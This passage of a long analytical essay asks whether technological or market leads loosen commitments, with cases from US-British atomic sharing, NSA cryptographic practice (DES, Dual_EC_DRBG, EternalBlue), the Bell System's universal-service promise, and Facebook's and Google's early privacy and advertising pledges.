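Sharing with Britain was slow to recover. The two governments negotiated in the autumn of 1949, but in January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. *Atomic Shield*, by Hewlett and Duncan, links the failure of the talks to his case. Nobody in Washington yet knew that Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who had helped keep the joint committee's records, was also a Soviet agent.

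Britain nearly regained the consent clause in a weaker form. In November 1950 Truman gave reporters the impression that he might use the bomb in Korea, and Attlee flew to Washington in alarm. Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Truman promised Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down".

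The promise lasted about a day. Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment that restricted the United States, and one reminded him how angry senators had been about the Quebec clause. In the public statement, which Attlee accepted, Truman said only that he hoped the bomb would never be needed and that he wanted to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the first promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged but kept it in their own files.

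Truman later accepted that the United States and Britain would decide jointly on the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency. This gave Britain a say over bombers on its own soil but did not restore the general right of consent it had lost in 1948.

The United States took longer still to share information. Attlee had asked for help in building plants, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 before receiving it. Congress relaxed the law in 1954, and Hansard (1955) records the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, announcing two limited agreements in June 1955. Full cooperation on weapons returned only in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Even then, Congress limited the exchange of weapon designs to allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves.

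### Bell on states that acquire the bomb

The political scientist Mark Bell has studied more generally how states change when they acquire nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Emboldenment* (2015) he objected to the common claim that the bomb simply makes states bolder, and distinguished six things they might do:

- press existing disputes more aggressively (aggression)
- take on wider interests (expansion)
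- act with less regard for an ally's wishes (independence)
- do more to support their own allies (bolstering)
- refuse to back down when challenged (steadfastness)
- settle disputes on terms they would once have rejected (compromise)

Bell compared a state's conduct before and after it acquired a usable weapon, and examined its leaders' reasoning for signs that the weapon explained the difference. For Britain, he looked for changes in the mid-1950s, when it could deliver its bombs by air, rather than in 1952, when it first tested one. He found that Britain then became more willing to act without American approval, made firmer commitments to weaker allies and resisted challenges more readily.

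*Nuclear Reactions* (2021) extended the work to the United States and South Africa and argued that states use the bomb to pursue priorities they already have. How they use it depends on whether they face a serious threat or are already at war, whether a stronger ally protects them, and whether their power is rising. On this account, a new capability changes what a government can get away with but may not change its aims. That would explain how American officials could drop an obligation to Britain without feeling that they had changed their principles.

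Statistical studies give less reason to expect a large effect. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing an opponent to give way. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo (2009) found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often states got into disputes, though they seemed to increase a state's diplomatic influence.

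An earlier statistical analysis had implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other, but Bell and Nicholas Miller found no significant difference when they used more suitable methods. Pairs in which only one state had the bomb had more low-level conflicts, but no more wars. Bell and Miller thought the extra conflicts arose because new nuclear states widened their interests, not because those states became bolder towards old enemies.

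These findings can both be true, since opposite reactions in different states could cancel out in an average. But only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and a theory with six possible reactions can accommodate most of what they did. Bell also studied conduct rather than promises. Every state after the first acquired a weapon that another state already had, so any change he found in Britain or South Africa came from having the bomb, not from being the only state that had it.

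### Scoring the case

| Test | Sharing with Britain | International control | Civilian custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Loosening began within months of the first bomb | The offer followed the bomb, and harder conditions followed the offer | The rule began during the monopoly and weakened from 1951 |
| Direction | Looser | More generous in 1945, then looser in 1946 | Tighter, then looser |
| Comparison with a state that had no bomb | Canada said it went on sharing | The Soviet Union was no more willing to accept control | None available |
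| Reversal after 1949 | Slow and partial | None | Does not apply, because the loosening came after the monopoly |

The British column best fits the view that advantage loosens commitments. American officials did not think a rival was about to overtake them. In the autumn of 1945 Groves predicted at different times that a Soviet bomb would take seven to ten years, five to twenty, or fifteen to twenty. As late as September 1948, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The United States narrowed its promise and removed the consent clause during this period, when, under the race model described earlier, such a large lead should have made it most careful. A defender of the model could reply that Truman expected the monopoly to end eventually and was already preparing for a race, but he could have prepared with Britain's help, as his successor did.

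The timing of the recovery suggests that British claims had weakened because Britain lost leverage. If the American monopoly alone had weakened them, they should have revived when the monopoly ended in 1949. They revived only when Britain had its own weapons and something to offer in exchange, just as its uranium had won it a few concessions in 1948. But growing fear of the Soviet Union after 1957 also gave Washington a reason to want a capable ally, and the record does not show how much each factor mattered.

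Civilian custody of the bombs supports the opposite view, that a lead makes commitments easier to keep. Truman could safely leave the bombs in civilian hands while no enemy could strike first with its own. The rule also had a commission and a committee of Congress ready to defend it. American leaders kept this rule, which people at home could enforce, but loosened their promise to Britain, a dependent ally that could only complain.

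Canada and the Soviet Union are weak comparisons. Canada had good reason to share with a much richer partner, and the Soviet Union wanted a bomb as badly as the United States wanted to keep one. The effect of the bomb is also hard to separate from the effect of peace, because the war ended seven weeks after the first test. Roosevelt had made his promises to Britain when he needed its help to win the war. Truman inherited them at almost the same time as he gained the bomb and the war ended, so even complete archives cannot show how he would have treated Britain if the war had continued after the test or had ended without the bomb.

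## Codebreaking agencies and the duty to protect communications

A codebreaking method works best while its targets don't know about it, whereas everyone knew the United States had the atomic bomb once it had used one. Agencies that hold such methods also tend to have two conflicting duties. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman set up in 1952, has to read foreign communications and protect those of its own government.

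Breaking codes and protecting communications rarely clashed during the Second World War. Germany enciphered messages on the Enigma machine and the United States used one called SIGABA, so the Allies could attack Enigma while protecting SIGABA. Buchanan points out in *Nobody But Us* that governments, terrorists and ordinary citizens now all use the same operating systems and encryption methods. If the NSA reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can fix it for everyone, including a hostile army. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to break into that army's computers, but American computers stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

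### "Nobody but us"

The NSA handles the conflict between breaking codes and protecting communications with a doctrine called *nobody but us*, or NOBUS. The agency tries to close weaknesses that other countries could use, but it may keep one secret if it is so hard to exploit that only the United States can do so. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, gave the example of a flaw that is useless without four acres of supercomputers in the basement. He considered the agency "not ethically or legally compelled to try to patch" such a flaw, and thought the agency could properly exploit it to keep Americans safe.

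Hayden openly reinterpreted the duty. The agency must still protect American communications, but on his reading it no longer has to repair a weakness that its rivals can't use. Google's condition on acceptable risk restricts a leader more than a follower, but NOBUS restricts a leader less, because the further ahead the agency is, the more weaknesses it may keep.

Buchanan describes a suspected example. Many encrypted connections begin with a procedure called Diffie-Hellman, which relies on a large prime number, and much of the world's software reuses the same few primes. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one of these primes a year, and cracking the first would make it possible to decrypt traffic on two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. The NSA is one of the few organizations that could afford such a machine, but nobody outside the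 agency knows whether it built one.

The doctrine depends on the agency correctly judging that no other country can do the same thing, which is very hard because other countries hide their abilities too.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA faced this choice in the 1970s, long before Hayden publicly explained the doctrine. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, wanted a single cipher for all the government's unclassified data. It asked for designs in 1973 and 1974 and invited the NSA to help judge them. IBM's design won and became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

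NSA officials disagreed about whether to help. Those in favour argued that protecting one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's. After they won, officials discussed how to limit the damage. One advantage they saw in a single influential standard was that it might drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency with fewer to worry about.

The agency then pressed for a shorter key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and settled with IBM on 56 bits. An attacker who tries every key has to work through

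2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000,000,000,000,000 possibilities

and each bit removed from the key halves the work. At a workshop in 1976, the Bureau estimated that its own computers would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in somewhere between six months and ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

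Critics also suspected a trapdoor in DES, since IBM would not publish all of its reasons for the design. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. The committee kept its full study classified, so outsiders could not verify much of this.

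Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his IBM colleagues had known by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique that was then secret. An attacker using it enciphers pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the difference passes through the cipher. IBM designed the lookup tables in DES to resist this attack. After discussions with the NSA, it withheld its reasons for the design because publishing them would have revealed the technique and given up an American advantage over other countries.

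As a designer of DES, Coppersmith had an interest in defending it. But Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had by then independently rediscovered the technique, and they estimated that using it against DES would take about 160 trillion chosen messages. The silence about the technique had therefore concealed how well DES resisted it.

The strong tables blocked a shortcut that any clever mathematician might have found, while the short key left open an attack that only a rich organization could afford. Together they look like NOBUS before the term existed, although there is no public proof that the NSA built a machine to exploit the short key. The agency also certified that it knew of no "statistical or mathematical weaknesses" in DES. A short key is neither, so the assurance was accurate but did not cover the main worry.

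By then the NSA was losing its near-monopoly on cryptographic expertise. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a key. The NSA looked for ways to keep such work out of print. Its director, Bobby Inman, circulated a draft law with prison sentences of up to five years for spreading sensitive research, but it was never enacted. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, he warned that uncontrolled publication could harm the country. Academics eventually agreed to a voluntary review that led to very few changes, so the agency accepted much less control than it had wanted.

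### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in equal shares. The NSA helped rig machines so that they looked secure but American and German codebreakers could read the messages.

In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. When the press took up the story, the company denied rigging anything. The BND sold its share soon afterwards because it thought exposure was too likely, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF used the agencies' internal histories to reveal the ownership.

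The NSA's duty to protect American communications was barely relevant, since the United States did not depend on these machines for its own secrets. The agencies deceived foreign customers, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Washington Post reported that BND officials were surprised by how readily the Americans spied on allies. Yet the BND, which had nothing close to the NSA's technical lead, took part for more than twenty years.

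### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 1993 the Clinton administration publicly proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the plan failed. Buchanan thinks the NSA then sought access to encrypted communications in secret, starting a classified effort around 2000 to undermine encryption.

Its best-known result is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict them can often read the messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the Bureau was by then called, included the method in a standard in 2006, after the NSA had become the specification's "sole editor".

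The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a mathematical curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number s. Leaving out some details, each run of the generator works like this:

output = s × Q
next secret number = s × P

Nobody can feasibly work back from the output to s. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

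d × (s × Q) = s × P

This is the next secret number, and anyone who knows it can compute every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the problem in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA, because they could not show that anyone knew d. A back door of this kind is close to a perfect NOBUS weakness, since an attacker without d gains nothing from knowing it exists. Users could avoid the danger by choosing their own points, but under the standard, products that needed government certification had to use the published ones.

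In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, but it advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in one of its standards, and dropped it in 2014. The NSA had also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator in some products. RSA denied that it had meant to weaken its products. Researchers had shown in 2007 that the generator could contain a back door. In 2015 the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to withdraw its support after that "regrettable", but he did not admit that the NSA had put a back door in it.

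By then somebody else had probably used the weakness. Juniper, which made internet equipment for NATO and the US government among others, had shipped code containing it since 2008. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably responsible, while Juniper denies having acted at its direction. In 2012 another intruder, quite possibly a foreign intelligence service, replaced a constant in the code with its own, so that the intruder could use the back door and anyone who knew d no longer could. The NSA had been right that nobody could work out d, but replacing the constant made that unnecessary.

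### EternalBlue and the equities process

The NSA also kept weaknesses that were much less exclusive. For five years it reportedly used a flaw in Windows without telling Microsoft. The NSA's tool for exploiting it, EternalBlue, let an intruder spread quickly from one computer to others on the same network. One employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite", and another said that the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the tool got out. Exploiting the flaw required no secret number or giant computer, so the NSA's access stayed exclusive only as long as nobody else found the flaw or stole the tool.

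In August 2016 an anonymous group, the Shadow Brokers, began publishing NSA tools. Someone, probably the NSA, warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published one of the tools, EternalBlue, in April, and in May hackers used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers without the patch. The attack, WannaCry, disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the armed forces.

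If the NSA did send the warning, it followed its doctrine exactly, because the duty to repair the flaw resumed once the advantage was gone, though this did little to help the hospitals.

The government already had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. It released the unclassified rules only in November 2017, amid growing concern about the stolen tools, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The rules commit the government to disclosing flaws unless it has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them (United States Government, 2017). A board with members from several departments decides, and the NSA provides its secretariat. One factor the board considers is how likely an adversary is to discover the flaw, so exclusivity is now part of the written rules.

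Rob Joyce led the NSA's hacking unit before he became the White House cybersecurity coordinator. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) describes a blog post in which he defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go unnoticed. He thought the government had a vital responsibility to weigh the risks and benefits.

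The charter strengthened the written commitment, since other departments now have a published right to argue for disclosure. Its effect in practice is harder to judge. In 2015 the NSA had already said that it disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not whether it had used them first. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it was still keeping secret. These counts also don't measure severity, and a single flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can do more damage than dozens of minor ones.

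On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and for the first time publicly credited the NSA with the discovery. The flaw let an attacker make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. Anne Neuberger, who led the NSA's new Cybersecurity Directorate, said the agency wanted to build trust with security researchers.

The NSA gave up a useful weapon when it disclosed the flaw, but this was not a hard test of its values. Exploiting the flaw required no special resources, and outsiders demonstrated working attacks within days of the fix. Disclosure was therefore the right choice even under NOBUS ("nobody but us"), which favors keeping only the flaws that others can't exploit. Giving up a flaw that only the NSA could exploit would be stronger evidence of its values, though outsiders would have trouble recognizing such a case.

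### The unexplained seeds

Some of the suspicion about the NSA has turned out to be unfounded. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now secure much of the web. The designers had derived each curve by scrambling a starting number, or *seed*, in a way that nobody could work backwards from a desired curve. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", though nobody could remember the exact words.

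In October 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rebuilding the procedure, and explained why it leaves so little room for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to choose any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only

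63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰ choices

The best-known proposal for rigging the curves needed about 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda still can't explain why about half of the valid seeds went unpublished, but the allowance of 16 curves is large enough to cover that.

The suite of algorithms for US national security systems includes the same curves, as Valsorda had noted when he first offered a reward for the answer. This was some reassurance, but much weaker evidence than the clock times, because an agency that believes in NOBUS might accept a back door in its own systems if it was sure nobody else could open it.

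These findings do not rule out a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, whose two points are a separate matter. But as with DES, people wrongly took the NSA's silence as a sign of guilt. The agency could have avoided 25 years of speculation by keeping a record of how it made the seeds.

### The opening of GPS

The US military also openly kept a capability to itself: accurate satellite positioning. From 1990 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), so civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres while military ones stayed accurate. In 1996 the Clinton administration promised to end the practice within ten years. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced that it would stop that night, and civilian accuracy improved to about 20 metres or better.

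Clinton said he wanted to make GPS more useful to civilian and commercial users around the world, and that the military could now deny the signal in a particular region when national security required it. The military therefore gave up a worldwide restriction only after it had developed a narrower one, and it kept its separate encrypted signal. The blurring had also lost much of its value. Ground stations, including the US Coast Guard's, broadcast corrections that let civilians work around it, and Europe was planning a rival system, Galileo.

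Even so, the government fulfilled a promise almost six years before its deadline. Anyone with a receiver could check this, but people outside the government can't count the software flaws it is keeping secret.

### Exclusivity, secrecy or a divided mandate

| Test | Codebreaking | GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Unclear, because the NSA had an advantage in codebreaking long before the cases on record | The promise to open the signal came six years after the blurring began |
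| Direction | DES became both stronger and weaker, later practice loosened in secret, and the published rules tightened in 2017 | Towards openness |
| Comparison with organizations that lack the capability | The BND and the Juniper intruder also exploited hidden weaknesses | Russia did not deliberately blur the civilian signal of its own system |
| Reversal when the advantage ends | Microsoft got its warning about EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had NSA tools | The signal opened once civilians could get round the blurring |

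The NSA kept facing these choices because its mandate was both to spy and to protect communications. NIST, which does no spying, dropped Dual_EC_DRBG once it had reason to distrust the algorithm. But NIST and its predecessor had relied on the NSA because hardly anyone else in government understood cryptography, much as the members of Michels's party relied on their officials. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's protective work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its spying and protective branches in 2016. The divided mandate doesn't fully explain the NSA's choices, however, because the agency had the same two duties when it kept EternalBlue secret and when it reported the certificate flaw.

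Exclusivity does better at explaining which weaknesses the NSA kept. The agency supported Dual_EC_DRBG, which only somebody with a secret number could exploit, and reported a certificate flaw that anyone could have used. EternalBlue fits less well, because the agency kept it for years with little more than a hope that nobody else would find it. The record is also incomplete because it omits flaws the agency has successfully kept secret. Exclusivity gave the NSA a reason to think that keeping a weakness was compatible with its duty to protect Americans. It did not create the agency's wish to read other people's messages, since agencies without a lead share that wish.

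Secrecy explains why that reasoning went unchallenged for so long. Until EternalBlue leaked, outsiders could not question the decision to keep it, and Juniper found the altered back door only in 2015, three years after the intruder changed it. The case of GPS suggests that the holder of a capability can behave quite differently when everyone can see what it is doing. The comparison is imperfect because a codebreaking advantage rarely survives publicity, so secrecy and exclusivity nearly always occur together.

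The codebreaking record fits the view that a lead weakens an organization's commitments better than the view that a lead protects them. The NSA used its lead as a reason to protect less, and it was more willing to disclose flaws that others could also exploit. The 2017 charter and the 2020 disclosure also came as foreign rivals were catching up, when its promises should have loosened if a lead protects them. But both followed the Snowden documents and WannaCry, so public embarrassment explains them about as well as the loss of exclusivity does.

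In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so foreign agencies are no longer the only organizations that might match the NSA. If the NSA applies its NOBUS doctrine consistently, it should now report some of the flaws it once thought safe to keep secret.

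## The Bell System, Facebook and Google after they came to dominate their markets

Market dominance is harder to hide than a codebreaking method. People knew that the Bell System ran most American telephones, and anyone could read its annual reports. Facebook and Google published their promises on the web. Secrecy is therefore much less of an obstacle to studying what happens to these companies' promises once their rivals have gone.

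Market dominance differs somewhat from exclusive access to a capability. A rival could build a telephone exchange or a social network as good as the leader's but still struggle to attract the leader's users, because each user benefits from having the others on the same network. Economists call this a *network effect*, and it can protect a leader long after its technology has become ordinary.

### Bell with and without rivals

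Bell had an exclusive capability in the strict sense until Alexander Graham Bell's two basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, because nobody else in the United States could legally offer a telephone service. The company served mostly city businesses, at high rates. Gardiner Hubbard, one of its founders, told its president in 1884 that it should behave more like a "quasi-public corporation" and encourage its local companies to charge less (John, 2005, *Telephomania*). After the Supreme Court upheld the patents in 1888, Hubbard wrote that the hostile newspapers showed "how unpopular we are".

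Thousands of independent companies entered the business when the patents ran out. A little over ten years later, they had more than two million customers, while Bell had 1,278,000, according to *The Competitive Years*. In many cities two unconnected systems competed, so subscribers to one could not call subscribers to the other. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, found this arrangement in more than 55 percent of cities with over 5,000 people between 1902 and 1910. About 13 percent of users, mostly businesses, paid for both systems.

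Theodore Vail became president of AT&T, Bell's parent company, for the second time in 1907. In that year's annual report he introduced the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Most historians and officials have taken this as a promise to put an affordable telephone in every home, but Mueller argues that Vail meant everyone with a telephone should be able to call everyone else with one. In the 1910 report Vail wrote that the system should be "universal, interdependent and intercommunicating".

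Vail's argument began with the network effect. Two separate telephone systems give everyone worse service than one would, and they are poor substitutes for each other because each has different subscribers. Vail thought that only central control could make the whole network work together, and he opposed forcing rivals to connect because small companies would then benefit from a network that Bell had built. He concluded that the country should have one telephone company, with regulators to hold down its prices. *For Public Control*, a newspaper report, recorded some surprise in financial circles when he wrote that regulation "ought to stay".

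Mueller thinks the argument would have made little sense as a promise to spread the telephone, because competition was already doing that. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other users. After a second company arrived, a business could subscribe to both systems for $94 and reach 21,000. Even the independents had begun to talk about universality, and in 1908 the owner of one of their exchanges proposed the motto "Universal Extension" of the independent system.

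Vail then won over or bought out much of the competition. Bell made it easier for independents that did not compete with it to join its network, which isolated the ones that did. Congress endorsed a single telephone system in 1921, and by the mid-1920s the last cities with two systems had only one.

### The promise under monopoly

Bell kept its promise in Mueller's sense, since a subscriber could now call any other subscriber. But the company's conduct in the 1920s doesn't suggest that it had also promised cheap telephones for everyone. In rate disputes, AT&T maintained that local charges should cover the whole cost of the local network, even though long-distance calls used the same wires. This would have justified higher bills for households. It would also have suited AT&T, since the states regulated local charges quite strictly while hardly anyone regulated long-distance ones. The Supreme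 Court rejected the method in 1930.

The subsidy that people later associated with universal service grew slowly. From the early 1950s, regulators had long-distance charges cover more of the local network's costs than long-distance calls accounted for. Mueller puts the excess at only about 3 percent of local costs by 1965, but regulators shifted another 20 percent by 1982. The average monthly charge for a home telephone, in 1980 dollars, fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980. But at least 80 percent of American households already had a telephone by 1965.

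The subsidy left AT&T exposed when new companies, especially MCI, entered the long-distance business. MCI contributed nothing to local costs, and it reached its customers over AT&T's subsidized local lines, so it could charge less for the same call. AT&T responded by presenting its monopoly as the reason ordinary people could afford a telephone. Mueller traces the new account of universal service to three texts:

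- In 1973 AT&T's chief executive, John deButts, defended regulated monopoly in a speech to state regulators called "An Unusual Obligation".
- In 1975 Eugene Rostow, whom AT&T had hired, told Congress that the Communications Act of 1934 had given the country a monopoly devoted to universal service.
- In 1976 AT&T proposed a bill crediting the existing rates with having promoted universal service.

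Mueller easily rebuts Rostow's claim about the law. The 1934 Act never mentions "universal service" and sets up no subsidy. The Federal Communications Commission, which the Act created, at first opposed using long-distance charges to subsidize local service.

### Did AT&T invent the new meaning?

Several historians and reviewers think Mueller separates the two meanings too sharply. John argues in *History of Universal Service and the Postal Monopoly* (2008) that Vail kept the phrase vague on purpose, so that it could win goodwill without committing the company to anything precise. Vail's aims included extending the network to places with poor service, and in 1910 he wrote of bringing the telephone to "every man's door". Mueller knows of similar remarks but treats them as grudging concessions to the independents, who were doing more to reach such places.

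The idea of a duty to the whole population may also be older than the slogan. According to a 2013 review of John's book *Network Nation* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, local Bell companies came to accept around 1900 that they should give everyone some kind of access. Angus Hibbard, the manager in Chicago, installed nickel-operated telephones in boardinghouses. This access fell well short of a telephone in every home, but it went beyond connecting existing subscribers.

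Miller (1997), in *Whither Unregulated Access Competition?*, accepts Mueller's account of Vail but doubts that the modern idea had no roots before 1970. He quotes Alexander Graham Bell's tribute to Vail for having "brought this instrument into every home". Bell was exaggerating, since only about 30 percent of American households had a telephone in 1920, but his words suggest that people already admired the goal.

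Peter Temin's history of the Bell System, which AT&T commissioned, also emphasizes continuity. Spinuzzi (2005) summarizes it in *Reading :: The Fall of the Bell System* and notes that deButts borrowed his title from a 1927 speech by Walter Gifford, an earlier head of AT&T. Spinuzzi concludes that AT&T restated values it had developed over decades, and did so because competition had put them in question.

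Two texts from the 1960s support the critics. In 1967, as Mueller himself reports, the economist Richard Gabel wrote that a different division of costs could make possible "a universal development of exchange services". At about the same time, a presidential commission on the post office, chaired by a former head of AT&T, recommended "universal service at fair rates". AT&T therefore probably took up an existing idea in 1973 rather than inventing the new meaning, and it gave that idea a false legal history.

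AT&T left its slogan's meaning vague for decades and gave it a broader, more generous meaning when rivals returned, not when they disappeared. The broader promise helped justify the monopoly, so it is poor evidence that competition had improved AT&T's values. Mueller notes that European telephone monopolies made the same defence in the 1980s, including in countries where far fewer people had telephones.

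### Facebook's promise not to track

A monopolist normally raises its prices, but Facebook has always been free to use. *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that the company used its power to lower quality instead. Once people had no alternative, the article argues, Facebook could make them accept surveillance they had earlier refused. Srinivasan had been a digital advertising executive, and she wrote the article to make a legal case against the company.

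When Facebook opened in 2004, it needed to look safer than its rivals. It admitted only students with a university email address, and its early privacy policy included the line "we do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". Cookies are small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. By 2007 there were hundreds of social networks, and MySpace was still the largest in the United States.

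In November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which tracked what its members did on other companies' websites and showed it to their friends. One man's wife learned from Beacon that he had bought a diamond ring. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition, and a security researcher found that Beacon sent data to Facebook even when members had logged out. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologized within a month and let people switch it off. Facebook closed Beacon in 2009.

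In 2010 Facebook offered other websites its Like button. A page with the button contacted Facebook whenever someone opened it, even if they didn't click the button. Facebook said it did not use this information to target advertising. Srinivasan counts the button's launch as a second attempt to abandon the promise, and thinks competition still made the company hold back.

Facebook dropped the restraint in June 2014, when it announced that it would use members' activity on other websites and apps to choose their advertisements. Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* quotes Srinivasan as saying that Facebook would now do "precisely what it had spent seven years promising it did not". By then Facebook had more than a billion members and MySpace had collapsed. Google announced the same month that it would close Orkut, its early social network.

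### The users' votes

Facebook gave its members a formal vote on changes to its terms and later took it away. In February 2009 it changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it keep people's material after they left. After protests, it restored the old terms and promised that members could vote on future changes. A proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote, and the result would bind the company if at least 30 percent of active members voted.

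Turnout in every Facebook ballot fell far short of the threshold for a binding result. About 665,000 people voted in April 2009, when Facebook had about 200 million members and the threshold was 60 million. In June 2012 about 87 percent of voters opposed a new privacy policy, but Facebook adopted it because turnout was too low. That December it held a last ballot on whether to end the voting system. About 670,000 people voted, 88 percent of them to keep the system, and Facebook abolished it.

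Member votes had never been an effective check on Facebook's power, even when the company was smaller, so its decision to end them doesn't clearly show that dominance changed its values. The system fits the display view at least as well, because it let Facebook show that it was listening while setting a threshold that members could hardly reach. Growth also made the rules more awkward, because the number of comments needed to force a vote stayed at 7,000 while the membership grew fivefold. Almost any change could then trigger a vote that almost certainly wouldn't count.

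### Market share, money and the 2025 ruling

The timing fits Srinivasan's argument only loosely. Facebook passed MySpace in the United States in 2009, the same year it introduced the votes, but waited five more years before it used outside browsing for advertising. If dominance had been enough, Facebook could have acted sooner. Srinivasan can reply that Facebook was not secure until its remaining rivals had given up, but that makes it harder to predict when Facebook would break its promise.

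Facebook also first sold shares to the public in May 2012, and its new investors wanted growth. Advertising brought in 98 percent of its revenue in 2017, and as Srinivasan points out, advertisers pay more when a company knows more about the people it reaches. A smaller company with the same business would have had the same incentive. Twitter began using its members' visits to other websites to choose advertisements in 2013, a year before Facebook did. Twitter agreed to respect a browser setting that asks websites not to track users, while Facebook ignored it. But Twitter stopped respecting the setting in 2017, when it was still much smaller than Facebook. The comparison suggests that the business model explains most of the change, and that dominance may have let Facebook go a little further.

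*Facebook Is Not An Illegal Monopoly* (Limarzi, 2020) was an early challenge to Srinivasan's claim that Facebook was a monopoly. In November 2025, federal judge James Boasberg ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which wanted to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp by Facebook's parent company, Meta. He held that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and that the FTC had not shown Meta to be a monopoly, partly because people no longer used its apps mainly to keep up with friends. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

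Boasberg was deciding whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the case, so the ruling leaves open whether it had one in 2012 or 2014. Germany's competition authority concluded in 2019 that Facebook dominated social networking there and had abused its position by combining data from other websites. But if Boasberg is right that Meta now has strong rivals, Srinivasan's argument has a new difficulty, because the return of competition has not brought back the old promise. Tracking became harder in 2021 because Apple required apps on its phones to ask permission first, a change Meta campaigned against.

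### Google's warning about advertising

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described their new search engine in an academic paper. In an appendix, they warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their example was a search for "cellular phone", for which their system's top result was a study of the dangers of using one while driving. They thought a company that sold phone advertisements would find that result hard to justify to its advertisers.

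Google began selling its own search advertisements in 2000, when it was still one search engine among several, so dominance can't explain this change of mind. The founders needed money, and they responded to their own warning by keeping the advertisements apart from the ordinary results. In 2004 they told future shareholders that the ordinary results were unbiased and that Google accepted no payment for including anyone in them.

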